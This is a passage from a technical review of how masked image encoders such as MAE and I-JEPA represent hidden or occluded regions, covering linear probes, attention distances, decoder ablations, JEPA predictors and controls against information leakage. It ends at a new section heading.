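Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It should be compared with a baseline, because embeddings often share a large common component. Suppose two unrelated pictures have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/10, but only because of the shared first component. Averaging over patches can also keep the similarity high when the network has restored nothing. If half the patches of a lawn are removed, the average over the remaining patches barely differs from the original average.

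A linear probe takes an activation vector h from the frozen network and computes a score for each class, s = W·h + b. Researchers use the labels to fit only W and b, then measure accuracy on pictures outside the fitting set. With 1,000 classes and 768 activations, W has 768,000 entries, so the probe can score well for reasons other than what the network learned. One check is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture, since random layers preserve much of their input and random attention weights also mix tokens. Probing the raw patches tests whether the class was already easy to predict from the pixels. Researchers can also shuffle the labels and refit the probe, which should then score at chance on new pictures. If it scores higher, information has leaked between the fitting and test sets, perhaps because patches of one photograph ended up in both.

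When objects are hidden, a probe's accuracy also depends on which pictures it was fitted on. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *The JEPA Predictor*, fitted a probe on features of full pictures and applied it to features that a predictor had partly filled in, and accuracy fell to near chance. A probe fitted on the filled-in features recovered the class, so the information was there, but in a form the original probe could not use. They therefore fit a separate probe for each mask fraction, which tests whether the information is still present at all. Keeping one probe fixed instead tests whether the features stay usable in the same way, which is a form of occlusion invariance.

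Their results for MAE's encoder alone, with a rectangle hidden in the middle of each picture and a refitted probe, show how much the choice of labels matters:

| Share hidden | Nine broad categories | 120 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.0% | 47.9% |
| 56% | 81.8% | 30.9% |
| 77% | 72.3% | 15.6% |

With three quarters of each picture hidden, the probe still identified the broad category in most pictures, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The surroundings are often enough to identify the category. Identifying the breed, where chance is under 1 per cent, requires details of the dog itself, most of which were hidden. High accuracy on coarse labels is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has inferred anything about the hidden part.

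The shape of the mask matters as much here as in training. With 56 per cent of patches hidden, I-JEPA's encoder reached 89.6 per cent on the broad categories when the hidden patches formed a central rectangle and 98.2 per cent when they were scattered at random.

### How far attention reaches in masked encoders

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, ran 100 ImageNet pictures from ten classes through a trained ViT-Base MAE encoder with no patches hidden. They found attention distances of roughly 80 to 120 pixels for every head in all 12 layers. On 100 pictures from another dataset, the values exceeded 110. In a standard vision transformer, by contrast, the early layers attend mostly to nearby patches and the reach grows with depth. The researchers took this comparison from the original ViT paper and did not measure it on the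 same pictures. They suggest heavy masking during training explains the difference, because an encoder that receives only a quarter of the patches cannot rely on close neighbours.

Evenly spread attention would have an average distance of about 116 pixels, so the values for MAE are consistent with two explanations. The heads may select distant patches by content, or many of them may simply average over most of the picture. Averaging does carry information across the picture, as restoration requires, but it would give a token under a fence slat much the same mixture as it gives a token on the lawn.

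Studies of related models found more local attention. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) found both short-range and long-range attention heads in every layer of SimMIM. The average attention distance shrank slightly with depth in SimMIM but grew in a supervised network and a contrastive one. *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024) reports an average of about 64 pixels at the end of the network for SimMIM, compared with 118 for the contrastive method MoCo.

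MAE-trained networks do not always attend globally. In *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024), the higher layers of a very small MAE-trained network attended mostly to nearby patches, while those of a larger one attended more broadly.

Differences in network size may explain part of this disagreement. Another possible factor is that SimMIM's encoder receives mask tokens during training, while MAE's does not. Xie, Geng and colleagues also found that the reach of attention varied with the fraction of the image masked and the size of the masked squares, so it is too broad to conclude that masked training makes attention global.

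The class token's attention maps, which many papers print because they look like outlines of objects, are even harder to interpret in MAE. According to *Beyond [cls]* (2024), this token gives around 40 to 50 per cent of its attention to itself. Fine-tuning lowers that share and makes the attention more selective. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) regards the class token as close to a random vector, since self-supervised training gives it no particular content. In the paper's examples, the token's attention map resembles a map of each patch's similarity to the average patch. If most of a picture is background, such a map can separate object from background even though the token has learned nothing about objects.

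### What stays stable when patches disappear

Shrivastava and colleagues also found occlusion invariance when they masked pictures. The embeddings of 100 randomly masked versions of a picture, all at the same mask fraction, pointed in nearly the same direction. Their lengths also varied little, staying between 92.4 and 95.4 for one picture.

In a harder test, they ranked the patches by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. They then hid the highest-ranked patches and compared the resulting average patch embedding with that of the clean picture.

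| Most-attended patches hidden | Cosine similarity to the clean picture |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.954 |
| 20% | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.852 |
| 70% | 0.805 |
| 90% | 0.665 |

Classification accuracy stayed high with half of these patches hidden and dropped sharply when more than 60 per cent were hidden, but was still 60.8 per cent with 90 per cent hidden. Within individual heads, most features that were consistently active on clean pictures stayed active with up to 50 or 60 per cent of the patches hidden. Beyond that, many disappeared, especially in the deeper layers.

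Shrivastava and colleagues obtained these occlusion results after fine-tuning the network with labels, whereas the attention distances come from the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a network to give the same answer for every picture of a class, so a stable embedding may reflect the labels more than the masked training. The single-image MAE in the first section lost its invariance when fine-tuned, so fine-tuned and pretrained encoders may not behave alike.

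Their blur test shows how an average can mislead. At the strongest setting, the mean cosine similarity was 0.79 and accuracy was 80.8 per cent, but the similarity was about 0.915 for correctly classified pictures and 0.289 for the others. Most embeddings had hardly moved, while about a fifth had moved a long way. The low value for the misclassified pictures suggests that a large common component isn't what keeps the other similarities high.

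The tested vector is an average over patches, and the visible patches may contain enough evidence for the class by themselves, so none of this requires the encoder to represent the hidden ones. To test restoration, an experimenter would have to compare the tokens at the covered positions with those at the same positions in a copy of the picture without the occluder.

### Where clusters, classes and objects become readable

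Shrivastava and colleagues plotted the embeddings from each layer of the pretrained MAE encoder using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Classes overlapped in the early layers and formed distinct clusters from around layers 9 to 10 of 12. This held for the class token, the average patch and even individual patch tokens.

A t-SNE plot of 100 pictures is only suggestive, because the method can exaggerate gaps between groups. The researchers therefore added a geometric test with 50 pictures per class. They found the few directions in which each class's patch tokens varied most, then measured the smallest angle between these directions for each pair of classes. The angles grew steadily with depth, so the classes occupied more separate parts of the feature space in deeper layers.

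An earlier study gives a less flattering picture of the late layers. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, classified each picture by its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space, layer by layer. MAE fell behind the contrastive MoCo-v3 after the third of 12 blocks. They also fitted linear probes to class tokens from one or several layers:

| Model | Last layer | Last plus best other layer | All layers |
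|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 67.7% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| DINO | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

Only MAE gained much from the earlier layers. A three-layer nonlinear probe on its last layer also scored 1.33 points higher than a linear one. So MAE's class information is spread over several layers, and some of it is stored in a form a linear probe misses. The two studies are compatible, because ten classes that include balloons, mosques and speedboats can form visible clusters long before a thousand classes become easy to tell apart.

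Claims that something "emerges" at a particular layer of SimMIM need care. Xie and colleagues compared the layers of their 2022 SimMIM model using CKA, the similarity score for whole sets of representations, and got values between 0.9 and 1.0 for all pairs. When they loaded the pretrained layers in random order and fine-tuned the network, its score on a pose-estimation benchmark fell by only 0.3 points, from 75.5 to 75.2. CKA can miss a small but important change because it is dominated by the directions in which features vary most, but these results would still be hard to reconcile with layers that have sharply different functions.

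During training, groups of similar patches appear much sooner than classes. Shin and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of all 196 × 196 pairs of patch tokens in MAE's last layer. The similarities were strongly polarised, with a variance of 0.075, compared with 0.003 for MoCo and 0.012 for a supervised network. The patches formed clear clusters based on texture and colour. When the researchers split each image into its two main groups, patches were already more similar within groups than between them very early in training, and the gap then widened. The overall pattern of similarities also approached its final form within the first epochs.

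Shin and colleagues also tracked how much attention MAE's decoder gives to mask tokens, accumulating the weights over layers. After about 50 epochs, mask tokens received more attention than visible tokens, which the team interprets as a sign that mask tokens by then hold useful information about the image. The rise in their share during training supports this interpretation. The point at which they overtook visible tokens is weaker evidence, because mask tokens make up three quarters of the decoder's input tokens and would receive three quarters of the weight in each layer if attention were spread evenly.

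Clusters of texture are not yet objects. Fur on both sides of a slat may fall into one group because it looks alike, and so may the fur of two spotted dogs. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for objects directly. Their probe takes two patch tokens x and y and computes the probability that they belong to the same object:

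P(same object) = σ(xᵀMy + b)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and M is a learned matrix. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

| Encoder | Best accuracy | Gain over that baseline | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Large | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |
| CLIP, ViT-Large | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
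| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |

(Depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. CLIP trains on pairs of pictures and captions.)

MAE's weak signal for which patches belong together peaks around the third of 24 layers. The late layers, where classes separate in the smaller MAE, don't appear to accumulate this information, at least not in a form this probe can read. In DINOv2 the signal is strong and comes in late layers. In one of the paper's examples, the probe tells overlapping deer apart and links disconnected regions of the same deer, a case similar to the dog behind the fence.

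Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the test with more controls. MAE scored an AUC of 0.54. This is the probability that a same-object pair gets a higher score than a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. DINOv3 did show the signal, but it faded with distance. For patches of the same object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the average probability fell from 0.69 for near neighbours to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. The decline appeared with three types of probe, so it doesn't depend on one decoder, but the size of the drop for DINOv3 varied from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe.

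Singal also used photographs whose annotations mark objects as occluded, which makes this one of the few tests on natural occlusion. When objects were matched for size, the patches of occluded and unoccluded objects were linked equally well. Without matching, occluded objects scored 8 to 10 points higher. Occlusion therefore doesn't seem to weaken the links between an object's visible patches in DINO-type encoders, but the test did not cover the hidden patches. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, so two dogs standing nose to tail would still be hard to separate.

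### When attention follows position and when it follows the object

An encoder that predicts features instead of pixels could behave differently from MAE, and Yamada (2026), in *SiamJEPA*, shows how strongly the result depends on training details. SiamJEPA gives two copies of one encoder separate, non-overlapping sets of visible patches. As in I-JEPA, a slowly updated teacher supplies the target features. The loss is, in simplified form,

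L = prediction error + λ · max(KL, 0.1)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ) is small when the summary of one partial view contains as much information as the summaries of both together. λ controls how strongly training enforces this agreement. Yamada then mapped the class token's attention in the last block. All the models below used the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

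| Training | Where the class token attends | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.00001, 75% hidden | fixed places in the picture | 68.3% |
| λ = 0.01, 75% hidden | the object, from about epoch 200 | 65.2% |
| λ = 0.01, 85% hidden | the object, from about epoch 25 | 69.0% |
| λ = 0.03, 75% hidden | never settles on the object | 63.6% |

With almost no agreement term, the attention covered the centre or another fixed region, whatever the picture showed. At λ = 0.01 it focused on the airliner, the frog or the one small goldfish in an aquarium. At λ = 0.03 the KL term fell below the loss threshold of 0.1 early in training and stayed there, so it no longer changed the weights. This can't fully explain the odd result at that setting, because the model with 85 per cent masking also spent much of its training near the threshold and still attended to objects from early on. Weight decay matters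 too. At λ = 0.01 with half the weight decay, patch features varied mainly with position instead of content.

Attention to the object did not guarantee better features, since the first model in the table scores three points higher than the second. Yamada's most accurate model, at 73.3 per cent, ended up attending to the background and the area around the object. The maps come from only eight pictures and one training run per setting, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often.

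To reach that accuracy, Yamada trained for 200 epochs with a shuffled teacher, which randomly permutes the target features among positions, and then for 250 epochs with the normal targets. After training with the shuffled teacher, patch tokens contained less information about their own position and more about the whole image. A probe predicted which of the 196 positions a final-layer token came from with 94.3 per cent accuracy after normal training and 18.7 per cent after shuffled training, against a chance level of 0.51 per cent. A classifier fitted on the average of all tokens identified the image's class from one random patch token with 54.2 per cent accuracy after shuffled training and 30.0 per cent without it.

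In the model with λ = 0.00001, the classifier scored 1.8 per cent on one token and 68.2 per cent on the average of all 196. The gap is wider because the classifier had never been fitted on single tokens. Yamada suggests that each token contains a large component specific to its position. If token i is s + p_i, where s describes the picture and p_i the position, and the p_i sum to zero over the grid, then averaging removes them and leaves s. In a single token, p_i is much larger than s. Conclusions about what an encoder's tokens contain can therefore depend on whether the experimenter averaged them first.

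Yamada also covered half the area of each picture with a block of uniform colour, which is closer to real occlusion than deleting patches. When the classifier was not refitted, accuracy fell from 65.2 to 34.7 per cent for the normally trained model, from 71.1 to 43.5 for the one with the shuffled teacher, and from 73.3 to 49.5 for the one trained in two stages.

The shuffled-teacher model still reached 52.0 per cent with a random 90 per cent of patches deleted, so this hurt it less than a block over half the picture. The block can hide an entire object, which random deletion rarely does, and it also adds false content. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but the results are a good reason not to predict performance under occlusion from performance under random masking.

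### How information spreads within an object

It would be convenient if the token for a dog's ear described the ear and the token for its tail described the tail. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this assumption on faces and birds whose labels refer to particular parts, such as a hat or the colour of a wing. They fitted linear probes to features from each part and computed

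part specificity = score from the right part − score from the other parts

The scores are mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1. A low difference can arise because attention carried information from one part to another, or because the parts are correlated in the world, as when a bird's head and wings have the same colour. To separate these causes, the researchers ran each encoder again with attention between the parts blocked in every layer. Any remaining ability to predict one part from another then has to come from correlation.

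| Encoder | Faces, attention intact | Faces, attention blocked | Birds, attention intact | Birds, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.061 | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| DINOv2 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| DINOv3 | 0.036 | 0.266 | 0.019 | 0.070 |

With attention intact, features from the wrong part of a face predicted a label almost as well as features from the right part. All the encoders mixed information between parts, though MAE did so somewhat less than the DINO models. On birds, the effect in MAE was small, partly because bird parts are so similar that specificity stays low even without attention between them.

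The comparison may understate leakage for MAE in particular. Aniraj and colleagues averaged a part's patch tokens for the intact network, but for the blocked one they used a copy of the class token that could attend only to that part. The class token is a poor summary in MAE, so its blocked scores may be too low.

Aniraj and colleagues treat this mixing as a fault because it undermines methods that explain a prediction by pointing to a part of the picture. But restoring information about a hidden object requires the same mixing, since the token under a slat can represent the dog's flank only if it receives information from the visible parts of the dog.

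But mixing is only a precondition for representing the hidden part of the dog. If every token in the picture receives some "dog" information, a probe will find "dog" in the lawn as well as under the slat, so finding it in a covered token would not show where the dog is. A fair test would compare covered tokens inside the dog's outline with tokens outside it that are equally far from the visible fur. Only a difference between the two groups would suggest that the encoder represents the dog's extent behind the fence.

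The spread also makes it hard to trace information back to its source. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that use misleading cues, such as a water background when naming a bird. They ran each picture with and without the cue. At a chosen layer of the run with the cue, they replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the run without it. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because the cue's influence had moved to other positions. In the vision transformer, the replacement stopped working at a median of 57 per cent of the way through the network on one dataset and 62 per cent on the other, or around layer 7 of 12.

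These networks were trained with labels, so the depth may not apply to MAE. In about 80 to 89 per cent of cases, the difference caused by the cue had begun to spread beyond its original positions before replacement stopped working. If a masked encoder behaves similarly, the slat may have affected the tokens of the visible fur by the later layers, and cleaning up only the covered tokens would then be too late.

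### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a probe on the token under a fence slat identifies a dog at layer 8. Four explanations would give the same accuracy. The encoder may have inferred from the head and tail that a flank lies between them. The token may have received a general description of the scene that reaches every position. The patch may include a sliver of real fur at the edge of the slat. Or the probe may have learned from its training pictures that this kind of fence usually has a dog behind it.

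Some of these explanations can be tested without modifying the network. Probing tokens from the lawn would show whether the description is general to the image, and using only patches that the slat covers completely would rule out visible fur as the source. Testing the probe on pictures of the same fence with no dog behind it would show whether it relies on the fence. Even with these controls, a probe on the residual stream reads the summed output of all earlier blocks, so its results cannot show whether the signal came from an attention block or an MLP block.

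A successful probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. For example, a token might have two coordinates, u and z, where z records whether a dog is hidden there. If all later weights multiply z by zero, a probe on z can be perfect even though the output depends only on u. Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 uses their same-object signal by removing it from the model's activations. Performance on downstream tasks fell, so DINOv2 does use the signal to some extent. The signal is barely present in MAE, so there is little to remove from that model.

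A failed probe can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a network makes little use of information it depends on. After Yamada's network was trained with the shuffled teacher, a probe could seldom recover a patch's position from its final-layer tokens. But accuracy dropped from 71.3 to 16.4 per cent when Yamada set the input position embeddings to zero, so the intermediate layers depended heavily on position.

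## Which part of the network fills the hidden region: encoder, decoder or predictor

A probe can find information about a hidden region at some layer without showing which part of the network inferred it. Removing, restricting or replacing a whole part gives more direct evidence. In MAE, the encoder might infer the hidden content and store it in the visible tokens, or the decoder might infer it later at the hidden positions. In I-JEPA and V-JEPA, the predictor takes the decoder's place. Most of the experiments in this section delete or blank out patches, and only the last two place something in front of an object.

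### Decoding each hidden patch alone

MAE's decoder processes all 196 tokens together, so a mask token can draw on the visible tokens and on the other mask tokens. If two neighbouring patches of a dog's back are hidden, for example, sharing information between their mask tokens could help the decoder predict an outline that lines up across both patches.

*Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (Fu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrossMAE, a model in which mask tokens attend to the encoder's visible tokens but not to each other. The network computes each hidden patch separately, so removing the other mask tokens would not change the result.

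The reconstructions were still coherent. On the hidden patches, CrossMAE had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.05 decibels and MAE had 20.11. This is a logarithmic measure of squared error on which higher is better, and the gap means that CrossMAE's squared error was about 1.4 per cent larger. A version of CrossMAE trained to reconstruct only a third of the hidden patches reached 19.97. The encoders were also about equally good. A linear classifier was 65.4 per cent accurate on CrossMAE's frozen features and 65.1 per cent accurate on MAE's. When Fu and colleagues let the mask tokens exchange information again, accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 83.3 per cent.

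"Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders" concludes that MAE's encoder learns a global representation of the picture, from which the decoder reads out each patch. Its experiment, which removes attention between mask tokens in the decoder, does show that hidden positions need not exchange information. The claim about the encoder is harder to accept, because there is a simpler explanation for why the reconstructed patches fit together. Under a squared-error loss, the best guess for a hidden patch is its average given the visible patches, which doesn't depend on what the network predicts elsewhere. The other mask tokens start without any image content, so anything they later contain comes from the same visible patches. Predictions for two hidden patches can therefore agree on the line of a dog's back, for example, whether the network inferred it in the encoder or separately for each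 patch in the decoder.

CrossMAE's decoder also has the capacity to do some of the inferring. By default it has 12 blocks, compared with 8 in MAE, and each block receives a learned mixture of features from several encoder layers, including the patch vectors before the first layer. The good reconstructions therefore don't show that the encoder's final output contains everything the decoder needs. Fu and colleagues split the reconstructed image into the contributions of individual decoder blocks. Most of the detail came from the later blocks, which drew mainly on early encoder layers. The decoder therefore seems to build the image in stages rather than simply read it out from the encoder's features.

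Two of their variants come closer to testing the claim. After fine-tuning, the classification score was 82.9 per cent with a decoder restricted to the last encoder layer and 83.0 per cent with a single-block decoder. A weak decoder is evidently enough to train a good encoder. But even an encoder trained on a single picture scores nearly as high after fine-tuning, so these scores are weak evidence of where hidden content comes from.

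The attention weights that prompted the experiment are also easy to misread. In an ordinary MAE decoder, Fu and colleagues measured an attention of 1.42 from mask tokens to visible tokens and 0.39 from mask tokens to each other. These figures appear to be averages per token, summed over heads and blocks. Multiplied by the token counts, the published values for each block add up to just under 16, the number of heads, which supports this reading. There are three times as many mask tokens as visible ones, so about 55 per cent of the total attention goes to visible tokens and 45 per cent to mask tokens. In three of the eight blocks, mask tokens receive slightly more than half.

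Shin and colleagues found that MAE's decoder attends heavily to mask tokens. This is mostly compatible with the finding that a decoder does about as well when trained without letting hidden positions exchange information, because an ordinary MAE decoder can use that exchange without needing it.

### From position to content

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023), Yue, Bai and colleagues examined where MAE's decoder gets the information it uses to fill hidden positions. They applied the same random mask to every picture and compared the attention maps of the hidden positions between pictures. The maps had a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the first decoder layer, and the similarity fell to its lowest value in the third. The first layers therefore draw information from other parts of the picture mainly according to position, while later layers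 depend more on what the picture shows.

The architecture partly forces this order. Mask tokens enter the decoder as copies of one vector plus a position embedding, so the picture's content can't affect their attention queries in the first layer. Once that layer has added information from nearby patches, such as fur, the next layer's queries can match similar patches elsewhere. Yue and colleagues also compared the similarities between patches in each decoder layer with those in DINO, a self-supervised model whose features separate objects from backgrounds fairly well. Deeper layers agreed more closely with DINO, though DINO is only a proxy for meaningful content.

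Even in the later layers, mask tokens attended mostly to nearby patches. Yue and colleagues therefore replaced the transformer decoder with operations that use only nearby patches. One was a fixed weighted average over about 5 by 5 patches, followed by an MLP. The other was a single convolution, which is a learned weighted sum, over a window of the same size. After fine-tuning, the encoders trained with these replacements scored 82.5 and 82.9 per cent respectively, compared with 82.9 per cent for the encoder trained with the transformer decoder.

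With three quarters of the patches hidden, such a window contains about six visible patches. If the decoder uses information from further away, the encoder must already have put it in those patches' tokens. Fu and colleagues' global representation would explain why such a small decoder works. Yue and colleagues instead favor the explanation that nearby content is enough. An experimenter could test this by changing a distant visible patch and checking whether the local decoder's output changes, because only the encoder can transmit the change in that network.

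Another experiment in the same paper shows that fine-tuning accuracy cannot settle this question. Yue and colleagues trained autoencoders without masking, requiring each token to reproduce a block of up to 112 pixels around its patch. The best autoencoder reached 81.8 per cent after fine-tuning, only 1.1 points below MAE, but a linear classifier on its frozen features scored 5.6 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for MAE.

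### When the decoder takes over

Liu (2026), in *A Toy Model of Masked-Autoencoder (MAE)*, trained small models on pictures that each contain one circle or one square. The models sometimes filled in part of a square as if it belonged to a circle, although a person could easily infer the right shape from the visible parts. The encoder and decoder were both transformers with attention across the whole picture, so they could use information from all the visible parts. Evidently, a model can still fill in a plausible local continuation that doesn't fit the shape of the whole object.

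Liu then varied the decoder's depth, using a four-layer encoder and hiding 60 per cent of each picture, and fitted a linear classifier to identify shape from the encoder's output.

| Decoder layers | Accuracy for circle or square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 82.9% |

The shape was harder to read from the encoder's output when the decoder was deeper. One explanation is that a shallow decoder has too little capacity to work out the shape itself, so training pushes that work into the encoder. Alternatively, the encoder's output may still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier misses. Yue and colleagues point out that in the original experiments with full-sized MAE models, deeper decoders instead improved linear classification. The reconstruction loss doesn't determine how the encoder and decoder divide the work, and the effect of decoder depth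 may not carry over from simple shapes to photographs.

### Letting a frozen predictor fill the hole

Nguyen and Nguyen kept the predictor of a trained JEPA model instead of discarding it, and tested whether its output improves the classification of partly hidden pictures. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into 16 by 16 patches and hide a central rectangle. The largest one covers 14 by 14 patches, or 77 per cent of the picture, and leaves a border one patch wide.
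2. Run the frozen encoder on the partial picture.
3. Give the frozen predictor the features of the visible patches and the positions of the hidden ones. It returns a feature vector for each hidden position.
4. Put the visible and the predicted vectors together in one grid and average them.
5. Fit a linear probe on these averages, with the same share hidden in the fitting and the test pictures.

They also used the predictor with encoders that had been trained without one. Each encoder arranges its features differently, so they fitted a matrix W that maps another encoder's features, such as CLIP's, to I-JEPA's. They fitted W on 500 complete images and left both networks unchanged. The results below are for the largest rectangle. The broad categories come from ImageNet-9, an image dataset with nine classes.

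| Encoder | Predictor from | Broad categories: without → with predictor | Dog breeds: without → with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | itself | 75.9% → 98.1% | 14.6% → 40.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | itself | 82.2% → 97.6% | 18.9% → 37.4% |
| CLIP | I-JEPA | 73.6% → 97.1% | 15.9% → 52.1% |
| DINOv3 | I-JEPA | 88.6% → 97.1% | 39.0% → 58.3% |
| DINOv2 | I-JEPA | 86.3% → 96.1% | 31.7% → 46.6% |
| MAE | I-JEPA | 72.3% → 83.6% | 15.6% → 25.2% |

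Translation alone doesn't produce the gain. When Nguyen and Nguyen applied W without the predictor, accuracy on the broad categories fell from 73.6 to 71.6 per cent for CLIP and from 72.3 to 69.1 per cent for MAE. W accounts for at most 29 per cent of the variation in I-JEPA's features. When only a quarter of the picture is hidden, the loss from translation can outweigh the benefit, as it did for DINOv2, whose accuracy on dog breeds fell from 65.2 to 60.3 per cent.

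Near-perfect scores on nine categories make the recovery look more complete than it is. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 56 per cent hidden, the predictor raised I-JEPA's accuracy from 24.4 to 34.9 per cent, still well below the 52.6 per cent that DINOv3 reached without a predictor.

### What the controls rule out

Nguyen and Nguyen tested whether a simpler filling would also help, since the average in step 4 otherwise includes many useless vectors from blank positions. They filled each hidden position with the mean of the five visible feature vectors most similar to it. With 77 per cent hidden, this scored 25.2 points below I-JEPA's predictor, which puts it about three points below the encoder alone, so copying visible features doesn't explain the predictor's gain.

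Next they used MAE's decoder to fill in the hidden pixels, encoded the completed image and fitted a probe. With 56 per cent of the image hidden, the probe scored 81.9 per cent, against 97.8 for I-JEPA with its predictor. The two systems probably also differ in their encoders, so this gap may not come only from the method of completion. MAE's encoder alone scored 81.8 per cent, so filling in the pixels seems to have added almost nothing. Adding the I-JEPA predictor to MAE raised the score to 85.6. If the completed images went back through MAE's own encoder, the difference of about four points between 85.6 and 81.9 is the fairer estimate of what feature completion adds over pixel completion.

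The third control varied the shape of the mask, again with 56 per cent hidden. I-JEPA's predictor added 8.2 points for a central rectangle, 6.2 for a rectangle elsewhere, 3.3 for a connected irregular blob and 0.4 for scattered patches. The last figure is compatible with no gain, but the encoder alone was already close to perfect with scattered patches hidden, so there was little room to improve. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the small gain to the many visible neighbours around each hidden patch, which leave the predictor little to add. This agrees with Xie and Alanwar, whose training runs gave much weaker features when the hidden patches were easy to interpolate. I-JEPA's predictor was also trained on blocks rather than scattered holes. A fence with narrow slats may resemble scattered patches more than it resembles the central rectangle.

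### How a predictor can help without adding information

The predictor receives nothing from the picture except the encoder's features, so it cannot add information about this particular dog. In the notation of information theory, with I for the information that one quantity carries about another,

I(label; completed features) ≤ I(label; encoder features) ≤ I(label; visible patches)

The positions of the hidden patches make no difference here, because the same central rectangle is hidden in every picture. Accuracy still rose by more than 20 points, which is possible because a linear probe on averaged features uses only part of the information in them.

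If two visible features a and b are each either +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they are equal, a linear classifier on a and b gets at most three of the four combinations right. If an intermediate network adds the product a·b as a third feature, the classifier gets all four right. The product is computed from a and b, so it adds no information, but it lets a weighted sum determine the label.

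A predictor can also supply general knowledge from its training. It has learned which content tends to appear in certain surroundings, from far more pictures than the 7,680 on which Nguyen and Nguyen fitted the probe for 120 dog breeds. A few tufts of coat at the edge of the picture might be enough for it to output features typical of a golden retriever. This guess is based on regularities, so it will be wrong for a dog whose hidden half is unusual.

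### Could hidden content have leaked in?

One pattern in the results calls for suspicion. Accuracy with the predictor sometimes rises as more of the picture disappears.

| Encoder with I-JEPA's predictor | Labels | 25% hidden | 56% hidden | 77% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | broad categories | 97.3% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CLIP | broad categories | 94.7% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| MAE | broad categories | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
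| I-JEPA | dog breeds | 46.8% | 43.4% | 40.7% |
| CLIP | dog breeds | 51.8% | 50.1% | 52.1% |

Each larger rectangle contains the smaller ones, so everything visible at 77 per cent is also visible at 25 per cent. A classifier that made the best possible use of the visible patches could never improve as the rectangle grew. Linear probes are not that good, and a rise of one or two points could come from the changing make-up of the average. Predicted vectors supply a quarter of it at the lowest setting and three quarters at the highest, and they may be easier for a linear probe to classify. The breed result for CLIP is stranger, because accuracy is the same whether three quarters of the photograph is visible or only a thin border, which will often show little of the dog.

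Such results would be easy to get if hidden pixels had reached the encoder. The paper's formula multiplies the hidden pixels by zero before the encoder runs, which would prevent any leak, but the description of this step, "post-norm zero-fill at the patch-token interface", is ambiguous. It could mean that the program blanks each hidden patch after standardising the colours, which is harmless. It could also mean that the encoder processes the whole picture and the program deletes the hidden tokens afterwards, in which case attention would already have copied hidden content into the visible tokens.

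The low scores without the predictor are evidence against the second reading. According to the paper, both conditions start from the same partial features. If the border tokens had come from a complete picture, a probe on them should have identified far more than 15 or 16 per cent of the breeds. A leak would therefore have to affect only the predictor's input, and nothing in the published procedure suggests one. A simple test would be to replace the hidden pixels with those of another picture and confirm that the completed features stay exactly the same, but Nguyen and Nguyen do not report doing this.

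Memorisation could also explain the gain on dog breeds, because that dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, on which I-JEPA trained. The predictor may have learned from complete versions of some of the test pictures. However, I-JEPA gained almost as much on the 1,000-class test, which used ImageNet validation pictures that are normally kept out of training. With 56 per cent hidden, it gained 10.6 points there, compared with 11.3 on the breeds. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require memorised photographs, but there is no such comparison with 77 per cent hidden.

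Yamada and Tsai (2026), in *PhiJEPA*, provide an independent check on a smaller I-JEPA model. Their encoder received only the 49 visible patches, so hidden content could not enter it. They trained a linear layer to label objects from the features of complete pictures, then applied it without refitting to the predictor's features at hidden positions. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 32.5 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent when the encoder received the whole picture. Copying the nearest visible token gave 35.8 per cent, although Yamada and Tsai warn that those tokens came from a complete picture and could contain hidden content. At positions at least two patches from any visible one, the predictor did slightly better than copying, with 33.9 per cent against 31.6 per cent.

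This test is stricter because the predictor has to put the right kind of object in the right place and in the encoder's own format. The result suggests that the hidden region itself was only partly restored, which doesn't contradict the 98 per cent on ImageNet-9.

### A covered block in a simulated task

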